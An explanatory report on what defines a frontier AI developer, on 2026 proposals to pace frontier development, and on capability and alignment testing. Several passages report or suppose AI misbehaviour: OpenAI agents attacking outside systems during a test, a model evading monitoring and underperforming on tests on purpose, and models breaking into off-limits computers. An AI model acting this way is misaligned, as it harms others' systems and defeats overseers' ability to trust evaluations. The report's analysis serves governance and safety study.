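# What it takes to remain a frontier AI developer

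## What makes a company a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that ranks among the most capable at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, with Meta and several Chinese companies close behind. A company that trained the best model of 2024 and then stopped would now have an ordinary product, and few people would call it a frontier developer. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, so the European Union and some US states define the term by a quantity of computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Other definitions use revenue, spending or distance behind the leader. Each definition covers different companies, so the choice affects which of them have legal duties.

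### How developers build a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have a network predict the next token, or fragment, of a text. The network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, estimated that leading models of the time learned from around 15 trillion tokens.

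Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, estimates compute (C) as about six operations per parameter in use (N) per training token (D). A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is close to the 10^23 that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two main legal thresholds.

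Companies pay for runs of this size because they can roughly predict the results before buying the chips. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls at a steady rate as data and compute grow together, a pattern known as "scaling laws." Increasing only one of the two soon brings diminishing returns, and Caputo notes that for years chips were the input in short supply.

Developing frontier AI costs so much that few companies do it, and a newcomer has to obtain chips, electricity and researchers before it has anything to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms are involved. The sums have since grown. Meta trained its latest models in a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class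 AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. The analyst Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments for future computing at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

The second stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Post-training once took about 1 percent of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. Developers had also found that a finished model does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power on each question. This inference compute isn't part of the training total, so laws that count only training compute don't account for the improvement.

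Training produces a file of weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, use the model only inside the company (internal deployment), or publish the file. Publishing it makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Open-source is a stricter term, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Even when the weights are private, a rival can still learn from a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers (distillation).

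### Keeping pace and being fit to do the work

The question of what a company needs to be a frontier developer has two meanings, which people often confuse. If the question is about competition, the answer is money, chips, data and talent, and benchmark scores show who has enough of them.

The question can also be whether the company is fit to develop frontier AI, meaning that it can find out what its models are able to do, protect the weights from theft, notice misuse, and hold back a release when the evidence is bad. A developer's safety capacity is the staff, tools, computing power, access and authority it needs to do this. That capacity includes technical work such as dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also includes rules, such as a safety framework, which is a developer's published account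 of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Outsiders can also contribute, including external auditors, who check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access like an employee's.

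An organisation can be strong in AI safety or in model development without being strong in both. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year for testing other developers' models, but it trains no frontier models. A company could also have a superb model and only a token safety team.

All the definitions in use measure how competitive a company is. How careful it is does not affect whether it counts as a frontier developer. The definitions therefore identify which companies need to show they are fit for the role, without assessing whether they are.

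### Four ways to draw the line

**Distance behind the best model.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it trails the best one by at most 12 months across a wide range of general tests. On 5 December 2026, for example, it would qualify by matching or beating the best score from 5 December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* also covers systems, meaning models together with the software around them, and counts companies as developers if they train a model from scratch or significantly extend an existing model's capabilities.

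Brundage and colleagues measure capability because danger comes from what a model can do, and inputs are only a proxy for that. But a company cannot know before training whether its model will qualify, and the answer can depend on the benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models on indices from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics at 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. The band between last year's best score and this year's widens when progress speeds up and narrows when it slows, so that very few systems fall inside it. Also, a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, could be dangerous while scoring poorly on general tests.

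**Training compute.** Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and so to carry "systemic risk". A company can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it as otherwise much like the California law.

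Compute has a major advantage as a criterion because a company can calculate it in advance, but it has become a less reliable measure of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. They also ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether a failed run counts twice if engineers restart it from a checkpoint, and whether a covered model that invents a cheaper way to train its successor passes on its covered status.

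Meanwhile, the fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. According to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and projections put the number at 357 by 2030, including 239 above 10^26. So the same threshold can be too broad and too narrow at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to keep the power to change both the metric and the number. California has gone some way towards this by requiring a state department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

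**Revenue.** SB 53's second tier, the "large frontier developer," covers developers that have passed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue determines only which frontier developers carry the heavier duties. Counting affiliates brings in a small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company. The test leaves out companies that rely on investors' money rather than revenue, however large their models, and revenue growth counts only the following year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

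**Spending by the whole company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on their spending instead of their models. Their sample clause covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. One of their reasons is that some of the worst risks don't come from any particular model: a stolen algorithmic secret, a saboteur on the staff, or hundreds of small models working together. Spending also changes more slowly than technology and is something legislators can understand. A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts and bank regulators have long experience disregarding such arrangements, and there are few firms to watch.

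Both authors accept the more serious objection, which is that somebody could build a dangerous model cheaply behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate such models. A spending test would miss them, as would the revenue test, and so would a compute threshold once training methods become efficient enough.

### Three companies

Invented figures make the disagreement easier to see.

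The *leader* earns $40 billion a year, spends more than half of it on AI research, and has just used 10^27 FLOP to train the best public model. The *startup* has raised $2 billion, earns $30 million a year, and will spend $1.2 billion this year. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a disappointing model, about fourteen months behind the best. The *adapter* is a specialist firm, which builds applications, tools or narrow models instead of competing to train the most capable general model. It downloaded an open-weight model that had taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was three months behind the best, then used 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve its programming. It earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million on research. All three companies sell in Europe and California.

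| Test | Leader | Startup | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months of the best model | Yes | No | Yes, if its training significantly extends the model |
| EU: over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | No |
| California frontier developer: over 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| California large frontier developer: also over $500 million revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes | Yes | No |

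Any sensible definition would include the leader, but the other two are harder to classify. By every test of inputs except revenue, the startup is a frontier developer and the adapter is not, yet the adapter has the more capable product.

In the EU row, the adapter does not count as the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP here, and the adapter used about a thirtieth of it. The first California row would be harder to answer if the downloaded model had itself taken more than 10^26 FLOP, because SB 53 adds the original run to later modifications when it classifies the *model*. But it defines a *developer*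 by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude the adapter even in that case.

Small changes can alter the startup's classification. A better training run would bring it within the 12-month limit. With a budget of $900 million, it would no longer meet the spending test. A sale to a large technology group would immediately make it a large frontier developer under the affiliate clause.

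Cognition is one example of a company like the adapter. According to the news feed *Models & labs* from AIAIAI.FYI, it trained its coding model SWE-2.1 by reinforcement learning on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But the "yes" in the first row would have limited practical effect for such a firm, because Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing scheme for closed models and consider only part of it relevant to open-weight ones.

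### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead every recent ranking. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among public models on the long-run index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks but calls it bad at software engineering.

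If the frontier extends a year behind the best models, it includes more companies than the two-horse race Parekh describes. In October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then within two points of the lead on most readings of the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, judged Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Meta joined the group the same month with Muse Wonder, though Fried pointed out that at launch its claim to match the best models rested on benchmarks Meta itself had published.

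Several makers of open-weight models are also within the 12-month limit. Raschka puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo about six. The Chinese company Z.ai qualifies at least in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found its GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model. In May, Sexton listed seven frontier models, including one each from xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Those three companies plausibly still qualify, but a list from May is weak evidence of their position in December.

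These rankings cover only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released to the public. Sexton records that in the spring Anthropic and OpenAI limited their most capable hacking models to selected organisations so that those organisations could patch their software first. In November Parekh wrote about insiders at both companies who fear what their unreleased models can do. Raschka warns that his figures have the same limitation, since a laboratory may have reached a given score privately well before the public date. The gap between leaders and followers is therefore probably larger than the published one, by an amount only the leaders know.

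The definitions are also harder to apply to models used only inside a company. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so running it only for the company's own staff doesn't count, although the law deals with the risks of internal use separately. In the EU, a model used only inside a company can still count as "on the market" if the company depends on it to provide a service to others, or if its use affects people's rights. A developer that released nothing would not appear on any leaderboard, but it would still be a frontier developer in California from the day it began a large enough training run, and it would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test as soon as it planned to spend the money. To place the developer on the 12-month scale, someone outside the company would first need access to the model.

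## The case for making frontier work conditional on safety capacity

No legal definition of a frontier developer depends on whether the company is fit for the work. The heads of the two leading companies now say that a company should keep building more capable models only while it can show adequate safety capacity. This condition would apply to internal work as well as sales, and it would get harder to meet as models improve. A safety team that was adequate for the models of 2024 could be far too small for those of 2026, even if it has made no mistakes.

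### From licences to disclosure and back

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, research institutes and some of the companies concerned published the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly once somebody steals, copies or publishes them. They wanted expert bodies to write safety standards and companies to register and report their work. For enforcement they considered fines by a supervisory authority and, more ambitiously, a licence to develop or deploy frontier models. They also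 warned that licensing could protect established companies and that rules written too early could lock the wrong ideas into law.

American law has been milder. An order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws that followed mostly required disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends that approach as right for its time. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would at least produce the evidence for better rules later.

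By June, Amodei thought that time was over, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. It would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their weights, pay people to attack their defences, and report incidents promptly.

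That proposal concerned release. Within three months Amodei wanted limits on development too.

### Why slow down now

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the research that produces the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Readers can reasonably doubt the timing of this forecast. But Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and did not present the July attack as one rival's failure.

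Amodei also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment work. He thinks critics were right in 2023, when people first called for a pause, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now misbehave in interesting ways that researchers can learn from.

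His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to verify its promises independently. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

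### The argument as a whole

The case for setting conditions on development, rather than checking a model before sale, begins with the risk of harm while the model is still inside the company. A model under test can attack somebody else's computers, and a thief can steal weights that the developer never meant to release. A check before sale comes too late to prevent either.

Nobody can tell from a training plan exactly what a model will be able to do, so somebody has to test it, and at first only the developer can. A company without the means to test doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. Its clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a company that cannot detect incidents has none to report. Proponents therefore want developers to show capacity as well as a record of good results.

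METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety practices, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). AI can also help with safety research, but it may save less time on hiring guards, rebuilding a network or working out why a group of agents went wrong. If capability work doubles in speed and safety work does not, each new model arrives with less of the safety work done.

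The last part of the argument is that good intentions are not enough, because a company that stops to fix its safeguards falls behind rivals that carry on. Anthropic's latest delay is six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September also came at "a real competitive cost". If every company has to meet the same condition, a company no longer loses its place by being careful.

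I find no weak link in the first two steps that would justify ignoring them; the harder question is what counts as adequate.

Aircraft regulators have decades of crashes to learn from and can specify how strong a wing must be. There is no comparable standard for a model's alignment, and a company with hundreds of safety staff and excellent paperwork could still have a dangerous model.

Two critics who want more caution make this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that they will do the same for superintelligence. He describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If that belief is false, a company could meet every condition and still cause a catastrophe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies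 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. So the disagreement is mostly about whether safety work can catch up. A condition that companies are able to meet will appeal to people who think it can, but others will see it as permission to continue.

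### Five rules for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the September plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Parekh gives a useful account of how they would work.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents, and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
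2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run inside the company, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** They would check that the company's safety practices work as it describes them, much as bank examiners do.
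4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing slows every company down regardless of how safe its models are. Parekh points out that thresholds also avoid directly cutting demand for Nvidia's chips.

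The power to block training is the largest change from June. Parekh, who thinks this power received too little attention, calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even if there were no imminent danger. Only this part of the outline would make frontier work fully conditional. The other principles would reveal a company's condition or slow it for a fixed time, without requiring it to pass a test.

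Amodei wants a federal law of this kind to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as content labelling, but not on frontier safety.

### What a waiting period would do

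For the first two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wording allows the company to use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he calls the two-week arrangement an experiment that may be extended.

The length of the wait determines how much it restricts development. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, which is hardly a restriction, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. The same wait also has more effect as research speeds up. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 percent if a generation takes 120 days of work, but by 70 percent if it takes 20 days.

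Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. On that assumption, the adopted wait of 14 days would add 84 days, and the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei said that an extra year could make a large difference, so by his standard the recommended wait might be long enough, but the adopted one is not. Both totals are upper estimates of the time gained, because a company can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

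The Straits Times attributes the gap between the two numbers to investors' pressure on Anthropic and other laboratories to keep releasing models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. A company that waits alone also bears all the disadvantages of waiting, which is Amodei's reason for wanting a law.

Anthropic has taken other steps, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists from the essay:

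- It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January, and will delay it further if its safety and security work falls short.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.
- It reassigned dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and is now transferring more than 100 others, some of them senior leaders of its capabilities work.
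- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

These steps demand a lot from a developer, especially the transfer of senior researchers, and they fit the definition of safety capacity well, but they are hard to judge from outside. The 18,000 issues could reflect a thorough search or a badly neglected network, and nobody can tell which without knowing how serious they were. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which at least gives an outsider the chance to check some of this.

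Amodei's wider hope is a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers prefer companies that have them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this effect but notes that a company has to stay near the lead to get others to follow, and that staying there also speeds up the race, a tension Amodei admits.

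### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Its *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, proposed a federal framework with common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He wrote that if a company cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down, the safety standard should come first.

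Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, not to startups or most open-weight models. Until Congress acts, he wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later copy, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI accordingly endorsed four California bills that month. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and had changed its mind after the recent jump in capabilities.

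On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Where the first limit was set would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

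This proposal is very close in principle to Amodei's pacing rule but differs on enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Parekh also compares the two and finds no government role in the proposal. It provides for weaker enforcement than Altman wanted in 2023, when he called for an agency that could take away a company's licence, although Lehane's call for mandatory federal rules still stands.

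### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit needs a measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

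loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the negative base-2 logarithms are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. That is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which also allows better compression, because a computer can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Two laboratories can compare scores only if they test on the same text and account for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

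*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large dataset. Progress in compression should therefore track the main advance in AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to start a comparison, although they show competitors where the company stands.

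Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity reflects gains from more efficient pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who prefers it to compute for this reason. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures.

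The main drawback of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the capability gained from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

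An independent estimate supports the first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improved on Epoch AI's general index when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. They improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a strict cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. This estimate is also the best case for a cap because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put the money into the other methods.

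Kaplan makes a strong case against using perplexity as the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would keep perplexity and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to reduce to one number that rivals would trust, because someone has to choose the tests and a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to do badly on them on purpose.

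### What is binding in December 2026

The laws now in force require much less than either company has proposed. The table compares the main ones with the leading federal bill and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that the largest AI companies made to President Trump in autumn 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty | Can it stop a company from continuing? |
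|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Large developers above the same compute threshold | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
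| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; signing the Code is voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House of Representatives | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits, incident reports | None unless Congress passes it | Not at present |
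| White House Accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None | No |

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

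California's law has more force than the last column suggests, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. Lehane says that OpenAI's framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. A company that published such a promise and broke it would be breaking the law. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, and the largest fine for a violation equals 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier, which would be a trivial sum for the leaders.

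Europe's rules come closest to placing a real condition on frontier work. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgement themselves, using criteria they set in advance, but the European Commission can challenge it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. That power covers only the European market, so it would not stop a training run in California.

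The FRONTIER Act would bring independent audits into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which conflicts with Amodei's wish for minimum standards that states can exceed. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a different, comprehensive AI bill, which would still need the president's signature.

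The White House set the accord's deadlines on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so auditors who start on time will at first have no common standard to apply.

### Whether the United States already licenses frontier AI

Some people describe the American arrangements as de facto licensing, with some justification. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. The accord adds promises made directly to the president. A company that depends on the government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill may feel unable to refuse a request to hold a model back, even if the law doesn't require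 it to comply.

Yet a licence has three definite features: the holder needs permission before acting, an official can refuse or withdraw that permission on stated grounds, and acting without it is an offence. The federal testing agreements and the accord have none of these, because companies entered them voluntarily. The California and New York laws penalise developers that fail to disclose information or break their commitments, but neither state requires approval to train or release a model. In a June essay, Amodei thanked the Trump administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a greater government role. He also asked for the government to be given the power to block a release, which implies that it lacks that power now.

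Informal pressure also lacks the protections that Amodei wants from a formal system. A company that gives way to a private request cannot see the reasons or appeal, as it could if it lost a licence, and the public may never learn of the request. Calling the present system licensing therefore wrongly implies that it has a written standard.

For now the companies decide for themselves. OpenAI chose to pause in September, and Anthropic will judge in January whether its own safety work is good enough for pretraining to begin.

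## Testing what a model can do and is inclined to do

A company that decides for itself whether to continue needs evidence about its model, and most of that evidence comes from tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and other protections keep that ability from people who would misuse it. Alignment tests check whether the model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by breaking into a computer that is off limits.

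A good result on a test of a model's abilities, safeguards or inclinations is weak evidence about the other two. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent evaluator's tests of OpenAI's current flagship model. One task was to get round the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent, while versions with full production safeguards refused every request. So the model has the ability, but the safeguards block direct requests to use it. Neither result shows how the model would behave if a harmless research task gave it a reason to evade the screening.

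### From a threat to a decision

Testers and outside experts start with a way that people could come to harm, break it into steps, and ask which steps a model could make easier. This is called threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks laboratory skills. If experts think this lack of skill stops most novices, a model that could make up for it would be dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that the threats they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

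The company then sets the level of ability that would require action, ideally before it sees any results. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process on its own once connected to the right equipment. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds. They leave a lot to judgement, because no test score corresponds to "meaningful" help.

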